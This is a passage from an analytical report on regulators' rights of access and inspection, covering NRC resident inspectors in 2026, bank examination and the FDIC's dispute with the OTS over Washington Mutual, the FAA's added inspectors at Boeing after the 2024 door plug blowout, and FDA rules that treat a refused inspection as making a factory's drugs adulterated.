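| Follow-up of problems and events, and checks on performance data | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan on March 25, 2026, with changes listed in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners chose to hold it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. They also kept the team inspection that had found none of the 12 White problems, but made it smaller and less frequent. The final total is therefore not exactly 1,245 hours.

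In April, the NRC's commissioners voted for a security inspection program of 149 to 170 hours a year. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that the NRC will also stop leading the mock attacks that test each plant's guards. By 2028, the companies will run these drills while the NRC observes.

The NRC keeps its minimum of two resident inspectors per plant. Their routine inspections shrink by a net 232 hours a year, and the staff planned to fill part of that time with work that regional specialists used to do. Residents would spend 40 to 80 hours a year on the new engineering inspection and about 60 on subjects such as security and emergency planning. The remaining time would be available for extra inspections. The commissioners ordered training for these tasks. The NRC would keep its daily presence at the plants, but residents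 would have to cover subjects in which they are less expert.

The staff argued that plants had become safer. Events that could have led toward a serious accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have averaged roughly half their rate in the program's first five years, despite a slight rise toward the end of the period. These figures are better evidence than the number of inspection findings, which depends partly on how hard inspectors look. But inspectors spent about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site during those years, so the figures can't establish how well plants will perform with far fewer. The staff acknowledged that less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of trouble. The commissioners told them to assess the effects by December 2028 and allowed for more inspection if safety declines significantly.

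A change in what counts as a finding may affect resident inspectors more than the loss of hours. Under the new test, a mistake that causes an unplanned shutdown still counts as a finding. One that might only make the plant less reliable in future is minor, so the public report will usually omit it. The company must still correct minor mistakes, and the staff expected the clearer test to reduce arguments and inconsistency. But when a resident inspector spots a weakness before it causes trouble, the public report is now less likely to include it. Region III, whose inspector had questioned the procedures at Point Beach, declined to endorse the staff's paper, which recorded a formal objection to the new test. The agency has not published the objection.

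The NRC is also losing people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power* that the agency lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more. By July 2026 it had used neither, though it had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 employees. The staffing figure covers the whole agency, so it doesn't show how many resident inspectors left. But the commissioners' March decision described agency resources as shifting "from oversight to licensing", which suggests that inspectors won't be the first priority for new hiring.

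The NRC has extended the maximum posting for resident inspectors at fuel facilities from seven years to ten. It added guidance on objectivity at the same time, presumably because an inspector who stays longer has more time to grow close to the facility's staff.

Section 50.70's requirement of immediate access was still in force in February 2026, but changes to other rules could make that access less useful. Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC until November 23, 2026, to overhaul its rules, according to the American Nuclear Society. One of the proposals that gHale listed in September would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, which could leave inspectors with fewer plant records to read.

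Operators of new kinds of reactors may have to admit inspectors without ever having one stationed inside the plant. Part 53 requires applicants and license holders to give inspectors "unfettered access". But the NRC's staff assumed two residents per plant only for today's large reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, and left open whether advanced reactors need residents at all.

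## Combining two sources of access through bank charters and deposit insurance

A reactor owner admits one agency's inspectors because it holds that agency's license, but a large American bank usually depends on at least two permissions, each with its own right of inspection. The charter gives access to the agency that supervises the bank, and deposit insurance gives access to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays insured depositors if the bank fails and so has its own reasons to check the bank's health. For years before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its supervisor decided how much the FDIC could see.

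### What a charter lets the examiner see

Bank examiners' authority comes from the old idea that whoever creates a corporation may inspect how it behaves. In English law, the founder of a charity could check how it used his property, and the king could inspect ordinary corporations. Lawyers called this inspection "visitation". In the United States, the legislature took the king's place, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Guthrie v. Harkness* (1905). *Visitorial powers* are the authority to inspect a chartered corporation's books and conduct and to enforce the laws governing it.

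Congress gave these powers over national banks to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Section 481 of title 12, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, opens all of a bank's affairs to examiners and lets them question its officers and agents under oath. The section sets no limits on hours, places or subjects, so it would fare poorly under the criteria in *Burger*, the junkyard case. The older justification is that a national bank exists only because the federal government chartered it. A regulator in another industry could not easily use that argument, since most American companies get their corporate existence from a state, not from the agency that wants to inspect them.

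Under section 481, if a bank's affiliate turns examiners away, the bank can forfeit its charter in addition to paying a daily fine. The section has no matching penalty for a bank that refuses to open its own books, so the OCC would have to use its general enforcement powers under section 1818, which the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution* reproduces. For a breach of the law, the agency can serve charges, hold a hearing 30 to 60 days later, and then order the bank to comply. The order normally takes effect after another 30 days.

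The agency can act faster when a bank's records are so incomplete or inaccurate that it can't work out the bank's financial condition. Once it has served charges, it can immediately order the bank to restore the records or to stop whatever spoiled them. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the order. A drafter in another industry might copy this provision, because a firm that wants to frustrate an inspector is more likely to keep poor records than to refuse entry.

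### Keeping other inspectors out

Section 484 bars anyone else from exercising visitorial powers over a national bank, except for powers that federal law authorizes, powers that belong to the courts, and inquiries by Congress. Without that rule, a bank doing business in every state might have to admit examiners from all fifty. Three U.S. Supreme Court cases define the limits of this protection.

In *Guthrie*, a shareholder who owned nearly a fifth of a national bank in Ogden, Utah, wanted to see its books to find out what his shares were worth and whether the bank had made illegally large loans. The directors refused, arguing that only the government could inspect a national bank. The Court ruled for the shareholder. It held that visitation is a public right to keep a corporation within its legal powers, and that an owner who asks a court to let him see how his agents run the business is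 not exercising that right.

In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank, N.A.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the OCC's exclusive position to a national bank's mortgage subsidiary. Wachovia's mortgage company had registered with Michigan in 1997, paid the state's fees and opened its books to state examiners. In 2003 it became a subsidiary of Wachovia's national bank and gave up its registration. The Court held, five to three, that Michigan could no longer license or inspect it, because the OCC already supervised the same lending. Congress reversed that result for subsidiaries in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

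The most useful case for a drafter is *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009, text on FindLaw). In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, wrote to several national banks asking for unpublished information about their lending, to check whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. He made the request "in lieu of subpoena", implying that one might follow. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him. An OCC regulation barred states from examining national banks and from prosecuting them to enforce state law.

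The Court upheld only part of the regulation. A state may not examine a national bank or demand its records on the attorney general's own authority, because that is supervision, but it may sue the bank for breaking a valid state law, because that is ordinary law enforcement. Justice Antonin Scalia explained that a visitor may inspect the books "at any time for any or no reason", while an attorney general who sues has to survive a motion to dismiss and follow the court's rules on what each side must disclose, and can be punished for abusing them.

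The boundary means that states need enough evidence to bring a case before they can see the records that might prove it. They have to start from customers' complaints, published data or a search warrant based on probable cause. Exclusive access presumably makes open-ended examination easier for banks to accept. But if the one agency with access does its job badly, other authorities may not find out until customers have lost money.

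### The insurer's separate right

Deposit insurance opens a second way in. Under section 1820 of the U.S. Code, the FDIC may examine any insured bank when its board decides that this is necessary to determine the bank's condition "for insurance purposes". It may do so even if another agency is the main supervisor. Such an examination is called a *backup examination*. Examiners may also look at affiliates as far as necessary to understand their dealings with the bank and the effect on it. (A foreign bank that wants insurance for a US branch or subsidiary must promise in writing to allow this.)

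Congress also tried to limit duplication. The main supervisor must normally conduct a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The agencies must coordinate their visits and use each other's reports where practical. They may still examine a bank separately in an emergency or when they suspect a violation of law.

The FDIC can end a bank's insurance if the bank breaks the law, operates unsafely or is in an unsafe condition. It must normally give the bank's main supervisor at least 30 days to get the problem corrected, then give the bank at least another 30 days' notice of a hearing. Only the FDIC's board can make the final decision. The bank must then notify every depositor in writing. Money already in their accounts, less any later withdrawals, stays insured for six months to two years, but new deposits are uninsured.

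That letter would probably cause a run on the bank, and the FDIC would have to pay insured depositors if the bank failed. Ending insurance is therefore a poor way to settle a dispute over access to loan files. The FDIC needs either the main supervisor's cooperation or a smaller sanction of its own.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, which regulators closed on September 25, 2008, was the largest bank failure in U.S. history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*. The bank had made risky home loans with lax checks on borrowers, and depositors withdrew their money after the housing market collapsed. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw federally chartered savings institutions. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual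 Bank* (2010) examined how the OTS and the FDIC had overseen the bank.

The OTS had all the access it needed, and its examiners repeatedly criticized Washington Mutual's lending standards and controls. But the agency relied largely on the bank's own system to track whether the bank had fixed hundreds of problems, and took no formal enforcement action. Until early 2008, it gave the bank an overall rating of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

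The FDIC had one examiner assigned full-time to the bank. Under a 2002 agreement among the banking agencies, it could send more only if it asked the OTS in writing and showed that the bank was undercapitalized, had a rating of 3 or worse, or was deteriorating in a way that might soon get it into trouble. The OTS decided whether the request met this test. The inspectors general pointed out that this was circular, because the FDIC had to prove that the bank was risky before it could get the information it needed to judge how risky the bank was.

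Section 1820 contained no such test. It left the decision to the FDIC's board, and the FDIC had accepted a narrower right than Congress had given it. The agreement mattered more after 2005, when a smaller bank that the FDIC supervised merged into Washington Mutual. Until then the two agencies had worked well together, and the OTS had routinely used FDIC examiners in its own examinations.

The FDIC asked for backup examinations in each of the next four years. In 2005 the OTS agreed but kept the FDIC away from Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender, because Washington Mutual's parent company owned it, not the bank. In 2006 the OTS refused outright. Its internal emails show that it thought FDIC examiners should rarely join examinations of large banks rated 1 or 2. After about two months of argument, which reached both agencies' headquarters, the OTS let the FDIC's dedicated examiner work at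 the bank when the OTS team was there. He had to send his requests for information through the OTS's examiner-in-charge.

In 2007 the OTS allowed another backup examination but wouldn't let the FDIC read the bank's home-loan files, because it considered that examination work rather than insurance work. The FDIC suspected that OTS examiners had not studied the files closely enough, and weak lending standards later proved to be a major cause of the bank's failure. In 2008 the OTS granted the request but complained that nine FDIC examiners were too many.

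The FDIC kept a separate rating of each large bank's risk to the insurance fund, from A, the lowest risk, to E. That rating worsened while the OTS's hardly moved:

| Assessment period | FDIC's risk rating | OTS's overall rating | Premium Washington Mutual paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 | $0 |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 | $0 |
| June 2007 | C | 2 | $0 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | $9.1 million |
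| June 2008 | E | 3 | $42.2 million |

The premiums stayed low because the FDIC's rules based them mainly on the primary supervisor's rating and the bank's capital. The rules left out the FDIC's own risk rating, so the FDIC could not charge for the growing danger it had noticed. Until 2007 it could not charge banks in the top category anything, and a credit from Congress then covered most of what Washington Mutual owed.

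More access might not have changed much before 2008. The FDIC's examiners agreed with the OTS's rating of 2, because borrowers were still repaying their loans and the bank was profitable. The FDIC's backup examinations did not lead it to challenge the rating until mid-2008. The inspectors general thought the loan files mattered, but it's hard to know whether the FDIC would have acted sooner if it had read them.

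When the FDIC disagreed with the OTS, it had few good options. By July 2008 it believed that the bank deserved a rating of 4 and needed another $5 billion in capital. Before starting its own enforcement action, the FDIC would normally have had to make a formal recommendation to the OTS, wait up to 60 days and then ask its own board, which included the director of the OTS, to act. FDIC officials decided it was easier to persuade the OTS to lower the rating. The OTS agreed on September 18, a week before the bank closed. The FDIC arranged a sale to JPMorgan Chase, so the insurance fund lost nothing.

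### Why have two regulators?

The best argument for giving the insurer its own right of access is that its incentives differ from those of the main supervisor. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, observed in August 2008 that the OTS, the main supervisor, wanted to help the bank recover, while the insurer wanted to deal with it early, when it still had value to a buyer. An agency that has rated a bank satisfactory for years may also be slow to admit that it was wrong. A second agency can question that judgment, but only if it can see the evidence without the first agency's permission.

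In July 2010 the agencies replaced the 2002 agreement. The memo asking the FDIC's board to approve the change, *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations* (Thompson, Murton and Glassman, 2010), states that the old terms had limited the FDIC's ability to assess banks that were deteriorating quickly. The new agreement expressly preserved the FDIC's full power under section 1820, whether or not a bank met the agreement's tests. The largest and most complex banks qualified for backup examinations automatically, so the FDIC no longer had to show that they were in trouble.

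If the main supervisor declined to let FDIC staff join an examination, the FDIC could give reasonable notice and carry out its own. The FDIC had to tell the main supervisor what it planned to examine, share its results and, before going directly to a bank, explain why existing information was not enough. If the agencies still disagreed on a rating, the senior FDIC official in charge of supervision would settle the FDIC's own. The main supervisor could keep its rating but could no longer delay the FDIC's by prolonging the discussion.

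The second right also has drawbacks. Two teams may ask the same bank managers for the same documents, and the agencies may spend time arguing with each other instead of examining the bank. At Washington Mutual, the OTS took the FDIC's requests as a slight on its examiners' competence. John Dugan, the Comptroller of the Currency, supported the new agreement in *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010) but warned against anything that would "undermine the primary supervisory responsibility and accountability" of the main supervisor. If two agencies can each demand changes, a bank may use one agency's position to resist the other's, and after a failure each agency can blame the other.

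These drawbacks seem acceptable when the second agency would have to pay for the first one's mistakes. The statute should then give the second agency its own right of access, let it decide when to use that right, and provide it with at least one sanction milder than ending the firm's business. For example, an insurer could raise the firm's premium based on its own assessment of the risk. If the second agency has no separate stake in the outcome, a single well-staffed regulator is probably better.

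### Examiners who stay all year

At the largest banks, examination is continuous. An examiner-in-charge leads a team from the main supervisor, including specialists in subjects such as lending, trading and computer systems. The team reads the bank's internal reports, meets its managers and carries out narrower reviews through the year. The examiners write up weaknesses for management or the board to correct but, like resident inspectors at a reactor, do not run the business themselves. Their agency can follow up with an enforcement order.

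The FDIC's team is much smaller. Its first full-time examiners, under a program that began in 2002, worked alone at the eight largest insured institutions and wrote a quarterly report on each one. Under the 2010 agreement, as Thompson and colleagues described it, the FDIC planned to station up to five people full-time at banks whose parent companies had at least $750 billion in assets, and up to three at other large, complex banks. It needed the main supervisor's agreement to station more people permanently, but could send extra staff temporarily if it couldn't get the information it needed another way.

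IndyMac, a California lender that also failed in 2008, was not on the list of the eight largest banks, yet its failure used up 24 percent of the insurance fund. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General therefore wanted better access to every bank with at least $10 billion in assets.

Regulators have since moved some resident examiners out of the banks' buildings and into the regulators' own offices. One reason was the concern behind the NRC's limit on postings, that inspectors may grow too close to the firm. Examiners can also compare notes more easily when they share an office with colleagues assigned to other banks. A bank regulator loses less by moving its examiners off-site than the NRC would, because most of a bank's risks show up in records that can be read remotely, whereas a badly fitted valve in a nuclear plant does not. But examiners who move out have fewer chance conversations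 with bank staff. The right of access doesn't depend on where examiners work, so a drafter can guarantee access in the statute and let the agency decide where to place them.

In 2025 and 2026 the agencies also narrowed what examiners look for. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and to rely as far as possible on the work of a bank's main supervisor. It also planned to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, under which examiners would generally have to show likely or actual material harm to the bank's finances. In January 2026 the OCC stopped requiring a fixed set of examination procedures for community banks beyond those required by law.

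Supporters of these changes argue that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork and too little on the risks that cause banks to fail. Washington Mutual partly supports this view, because its examiners recorded hundreds of problems without forcing the bank to fix the ones that mattered. But the case also shows two dangers. The 2002 agreement told the FDIC to rely on the main supervisor as much as possible, and that supervisor was wrong. Under the changes, an examiner who wanted to stop the bank's risky lending in 2005 would also have had to prove likely material harm from loans that most borrowers were still repaying.

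### What the public can't see

Examination reports, ratings and related correspondence are *confidential supervisory information*, which a bank generally may not publish. The OCC noted in a footnote to its 2004 rule on visitorial powers that it owns the examination reports, even though the bank receives them. Under the rule the Court considered in *Cuomo*, someone suing a bank could use the courts to obtain the bank's ordinary records but not the OCC's unpublished information.

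Secrecy makes bankers more willing to talk. A manager who admits to an examiner that a loan portfolio looks weak doesn't expect to read about it in the newspaper or hear it quoted in a shareholder's lawsuit. Federal law also lets a bank give its regulator a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against everyone else, which removes one reason for its lawyers to withhold it. Secrecy especially helps resident examiners, because much of their job is informal conversation.

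Banks have another reason for secrecy that most industries lack. Publishing a critical report on a bank can cause depositors to withdraw their money and bring about the failure that the examiner feared, whereas publishing a critical NRC report on a reactor doesn't make the reactor more dangerous. Congress made publication a sanction for national banks that don't act on the OCC's recommendations within 120 days. The Federal Reserve's text of section 481 allows the Comptroller to publish such a bank's examination report after giving the bank 90 days' notice.

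The same secrecy protects the regulator from criticism. In 2007 investors and depositors could not see that the FDIC's rating of Washington Mutual had been worse than the OTS's for years, or that the two agencies were arguing over loan files. The public learned the details in April 2010, about 19 months after the bank closed. The law requires an inspector general's review when a failure causes a large enough loss to the insurance fund, and Washington Mutual's failure caused none. The inspectors general wrote their report anyway because they thought Congress needed it for the reforms it was considering.

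A drafter who promises firms confidentiality should therefore give someone outside the regulator a standing right to read the files, both before and after a failure. Section 484 already allows for this at national banks by preserving the right of Congress and its authorized committees to conduct their own inquiries.

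## Raising inspection levels under an aircraft production certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roughly doubled the number of inspectors assigned to Boeing's factories within about a year of a January 2024 accident. It needed no new law to do so, because the rule that requires Boeing to admit inspectors does not specify how many. The agency could send as many as it could hire, and the same rule had allowed it to assign far fewer before the accident.

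### Three certificates and one open-ended duty

An American airliner depends on three kinds of certificate. A *type certificate* approves the design. A *production certificate* lets a company build copies of it. An *airworthiness certificate*, issued at the end of production, confirms that one airplane is safe to operate.

The FAA can judge a design from drawings and tests, and it can inspect a finished airplane, but it can't determine from these whether the factory will build later airplanes correctly. For that it relies on the company's quality system, which it can check only by watching the system at work, so the right to enter the factory comes with the production certificate.

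The FAA's powers come from one chapter of federal law, the U.S. Code's *Safety Regulation* (2011). Section 44702 lets the agency issue all three certificates. Under section 44704, it grants a production certificate once it finds that the copies will match the approved design, and it can add terms that safety requires. Section 44709 lets it amend, suspend or revoke certificates it has granted.

Section 21.137 of the FAA's regulations requires a quality system with 15 elements, such as control of suppliers and tools, and procedures for keeping defective parts off airplanes. Under section 21.140, titled *Inspections and tests* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that holds or applies for a production certificate must let the FAA inspect its quality system, facilities, technical data and products, and witness any tests. This duty extends to suppliers' factories. Its only stated limit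 is that the inspection be "necessary to determine compliance" with the FAA's rules.

Unlike the reactor rule, section 21.140 doesn't require the company to provide inspectors with an office or immediate entry, or forbid staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. It also doesn't mention employee interviews or specify the number of inspectors. A court applying *Burger* might want tighter limits on the time and frequency of inspections, but a company that needs the FAA's approval to sell its airplanes has little reason to challenge the rule in court.

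### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

Section 44702 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA delegate inspections and the issuing of certificates to private people. The agency can withdraw that authority at any time. Since 2009 it has delegated work to manufacturers through a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays the members of its ODA unit, but they act for the FAA when they inspect an airplane or sign its airworthiness certificate.

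Delegation reduces the FAA's workload and makes use of people who know the product well, but it risks exposing them to pressure from an employer that wants the airplane delivered. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, reports that FAA managers thought this pressure was most likely at the final inspection, because the airworthiness certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before delivery. Boeing could present an airplane to its ODA inspectors at any time, but had to schedule an appointment when FAA staff did the same job.

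The agency was slow to deal with complaints of such pressure. The FAA had closed 14 of the 34 allegations that the auditors reviewed, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

By then the FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for two Boeing models. In November 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, it decided that only its own employees would issue them for that model. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of problems with production quality.

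### More than 300 audits

Judged by the number of audits, the FAA was using its access heavily. From fiscal 2021 through 2023, it completed more than 300 audits of 737 and 787 production and of Boeing's suppliers, when its policy required 54.

Despite their number, those audits left gaps in coverage. Final assembly of the two models involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors chose what to examine according to their own experience and whatever was happening on the floor that day. They rarely came unannounced or outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they missed jobs that Boeing does when fewer workers are around, such as pressurizing an airplane. The FAA's audit database recorded a process only when an inspector found something wrong with it, so nobody could use it to find out which processes the agency had never checked.

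Boeing kept data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 assembly plant produced the most work that had to be redone. The FAA's inspectors didn't ask for this data when they assessed risks at the plant, and no rule required them to.

The FAA missed a larger problem with the 787's fuselage. Boeing requires a supplier to inspect an early part thoroughly to prove that its process can produce good parts. One supplier first did this on the 534th fuselage section it made. Only one of the airplane's seven sections had a completed inspection of this kind, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had realized this before the auditors asked.

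When inspectors did find faults, they usually treated them as isolated. They recorded 107 violations related to inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classed only three as systemic. One of the violations they classed as isolated involved faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every airplane. The FAA requires a company to look for the root cause only when a violation is classed as systemic.

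### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the airplane about two months earlier. Workers at its factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets and then closed it without the bolts that hold it in place.

None of the technicians who specialized in this job was working when the door plug was reinstalled. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, reported in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that nobody properly documented the work, so no quality inspector checked it. The NTSB also listed the FAA's poor audit planning as a contributing cause. According to its report, as quoted by CBS News, the FAA had failed to make sure that Boeing dealt with "repetitive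 and systemic" problems in how it removed parts.

Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted to senators that June that his agency had been "too hands off" and too focused on paperwork. He also said that no FAA inspectors were in the factory when workers installed the plug, according to Isidore and Wallace in *FAA was ‘too hands-off’ in watching troubled planemaker Boeing, agency head says*.

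An inspector on the floor probably would not have prevented the accident. Renton has about 12,000 employees and more than a million square feet of floor, and an inspector would have had to be at the right airplane at the right moment. The FAA also had a chance to catch the problem at the end of production, because by 2023 only its own employees could certify a 737 MAX, including this one. Inspectors had a better chance of noticing earlier that Boeing's workers kept removing parts without recording it. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* therefore recommends that the FAA keep audit records for more than five years and let inspectors consult them when they plan their work.

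### Six weeks of close inspection

The FAA grounded 171 airplanes the day after the accident and soon sent about 35 people to examine 737 MAX production at Renton and at Spirit AeroSystems in Wichita, Kansas, which built the fuselages. The audit ran from January 8 to February 15. The FAA gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice. It usually gives a week or two for a routine audit, though no rule requires any notice.

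The FAA published only a brief summary. The details came out that September in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a staff memo based on the agency's 116-page letter to Boeing. In the letter, the FAA alleged 97 violations by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. In 23 instances, employees had not followed the process or were not proficient at the job.

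One mechanic had no suitable tool for measuring a gap near a door, so he used a one-inch piece of ruler that he kept in his wallet. He had done this for at least three years, was teaching a trainee to do the same, and said the other door mechanics measured the gap that way too. A Boeing quality inspector had seen him do it. An FAA inspector could have discovered the practice just by watching him work, whereas an audit of the paperwork would have shown a completed measurement.

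The audit also found that a Boeing procedure let quality staff delete records the company had to keep for more than ten years, and that nobody controlled scrapped parts from when they left secure storage until they were destroyed.

Over the three previous fiscal years, the FAA had opened about 400 cases against Boeing on its own initiative, or roughly 11 a month across the whole company. The special audit produced 118 allegations about one model in six weeks. Cases and allegations aren't quite the same thing, and the FAA was inspecting more closely than usual during the audit. But most of these practices probably existed before the accident, when the FAA had the same right to inspect them.

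### From 24 inspectors to 53

Before the accident, the FAA had 24 inspectors at Boeing and Spirit. Clay Foushee, a former head of the FAA's internal audit office, told Roll Call (2024) that they were "not for in-depth checks." By June 2024 the number was in the low 30s, and Whitaker had set a target of 55. In January 2025 The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that there were about 53, spread across Boeing's plants in Renton, Everett and Charleston and Spirit's plant in Wichita.

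In February 2024, AVweb's *Whitaker Describes Boeing Clampdown* reported about 25 inspectors on the Renton line alone, but HeraldNet reported only 11 there in September. The earlier number probably included people on the temporary audit. Eleven inspectors is about one for every 1,100 employees. Several senators thought that was too few, while Whitaker called it a good start.

*FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing* (Whitaker, 2024) describes an "audit plus inspection" approach, in which the added inspectors talk to employees, check the work at critical points in production and compare Boeing's reported quality measures with the FAA's own.

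Section 21.140 didn't change during this time, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) already contained the same duty. Staffing limited the FAA, which pays its staff from public money and had trouble finding suitable candidates. Senator Maria Cantwell told Whitaker she had heard of an inspector whose safety experience was in the dairy industry. He replied that the agency was putting its most experienced people on Boeing.

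### Thirty-eight airplanes a month

In January 2024, the FAA also stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, which held it to 38 airplanes a month. Boeing had been building 52 a month in mid-2018. The limit was a much milder sanction than revoking Boeing's production certificate, and it gave the company a reason to satisfy the inspectors.

At first the limit had little direct effect, because Boeing voluntarily slowed its lines below 38. The limit didn't remove the pressure on workers either. In a company survey that May, only 47 percent of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

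In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). Boeing (2026) said in July that it was on track to reach 47 and planned to increase to 52 once it opens another assembly line, in Everett. That line passed an important regulatory step in November, but Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported that the FAA must still finish an audit before Boeing can deliver airplanes from it.

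### Returning the final check to Boeing

FAA officials had first proposed letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in August 2023, five months before the door plug blew out. The official who drafted the request believed that quality was steadily improving, but the inspector general's staff analyzed the same official's data and found that the average number of problems per final 737 inspection had risen by almost three between December 2020 and July 2023. The managers behind the request didn't know about the open investigations into undue pressure, and the FAA could not produce any criteria for deciding when Boeing was ready. Senior officials had not approved the request when the accident happened.

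The second attempt was more careful. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes, which let the FAA compare the results. After eight months, the FAA found that production quality looked much the same whoever had issued the certificates. FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes from July 20.

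Alternating weeks is a sensible test because both sets of inspectors saw airplanes from the same factories in the same period. But the announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them, so their behavior could change now that the comparison is over. The FAA argues more convincingly that its inspectors are more useful earlier in production, where they can catch a fault before other work hides it. The door plug case supports this, since an FAA final inspection had not found the missing bolts.

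### What the added inspectors have found

There is little public evidence on whether the added inspectors have improved production quality. The best-documented findings come from the special audit, which ended before most of them arrived. Since then, the FAA has reported consistent production quality, and Boeing has reported 30 to 40 percent less rework on fuselages from Wichita since it bought that plant. The inspectors may have contributed, but slower production, better training and the change of ownership could each explain part of the improvement. The NRC publishes graded findings for individual reactors, but outsiders have nothing equivalent for Boeing's factories. Even the FAA may observe less directly than the number of inspectors suggests. Broderick reported in *Amid Surveillance Push, FAA Still Largely Reliant On Boeing’s Data* that the agency still depended heavily on data from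 the company.

In August 2026 the FAA (2026) said that inspectors would remain at Boeing's plants but did not say how many. Whitaker had called the new approach permanent, but he left in January 2025, and section 21.140 would let a successor cut the number of inspectors back to 24 as easily as he raised it to 53. A shortage of money can also reduce inspection without anyone deciding to inspect less. An inspector general's audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines, covered by Newsday, found that managers short of staff or travel funds had told inspectors to examine maintenance "virtually," although agency policy was to postpone such visits.

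A drafter can keep the FAA's open-ended duty, which let the agency respond to an accident within days, and add a minimum level of inspection. The statute could set a minimum number of inspectors for each major site, require some night and weekend visits, and make the agency publish each year how many inspectors it had at each site and which parts of the operation they examined.

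## Making refusal costly without an operating license in drug manufacturing

Boeing needs a production certificate to build airplanes under its own quality system, but most drug factories that supply the United States need no comparable permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They have to register with the agency, and new drugs need its approval before sale, but there is no general operating license for FDA to revoke. Instead, since 2012, federal law has made a factory's drugs illegal to sell if the factory obstructs an inspection.

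### What inspectors may see

FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) quotes Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets FDA inspectors enter any factory or warehouse that makes or holds drugs for sale across state lines. Inspectors must show credentials and hand over a written notice, and the inspection must be reasonable in timing, extent and manner. The section doesn't mention a warrant. FDA cites *Biswell*, the gun dealer case, to support inspections on these terms.

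At factories that make medicines for people, inspectors may examine records, processes and controls that bear on whether a drug is mislabeled or *adulterated*, the legal term for drugs that are contaminated, below strength or made under substandard conditions. They may not examine financial data, prices, most sales data, most personnel files and some research data. A drafter worried about a court challenge would do better to copy this list of exclusions than to follow the national bank law, which has none.

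In 2012 Congress also let FDA demand records from a drug factory before an inspection or instead of one, so the agency can check a factory without traveling to it.

The U.S. Code makes it a crime to refuse entry or access to these records. But a prosecutor has to bring a case and prove it, and a conviction wouldn't by itself take the company's drugs off the market.

### From a refusal to a ban on sales

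Before 2012, a badly run drug factory could benefit from refusing an inspection. To act against its drugs, the FDA generally had to show that something was wrong with them or with how they were made, and a refusal kept inspectors from gathering that evidence at the factory.

Congress dealt with this in July 2012 by adding section 501(j) to the Act. It treats a drug as adulterated if the owner or agent of the factory where it was made, packed or stored "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses entry. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017. For a foreign factory, it works like this:

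1. The factory refuses an inspection, or obstructs one without a reasonable explanation.
2. Section 501(j) makes every drug from the factory adulterated. On its face, this includes drugs made before the refusal.
3. Federal law already bans the sale of adulterated drugs across state lines. At the border, FDA can refuse a drug that merely appears to be adulterated.
4. FDA adds the factory to Import Alert 66-79, its list of foreign drug makers that have refused inspection. Its border staff can then detain the factory's shipments without examining them.
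5. According to the text of the alert published by FDA (2026), detention should generally continue until the agency has completed an inspection.

FDA only has to show that the factory obstructed an inspection; it doesn't have to test the drugs. The agency keeps a separate list, *Import Alert 66-40*, for factories that fail inspections, and it needs evidence of poor manufacturing methods or controls to add a factory to that list.

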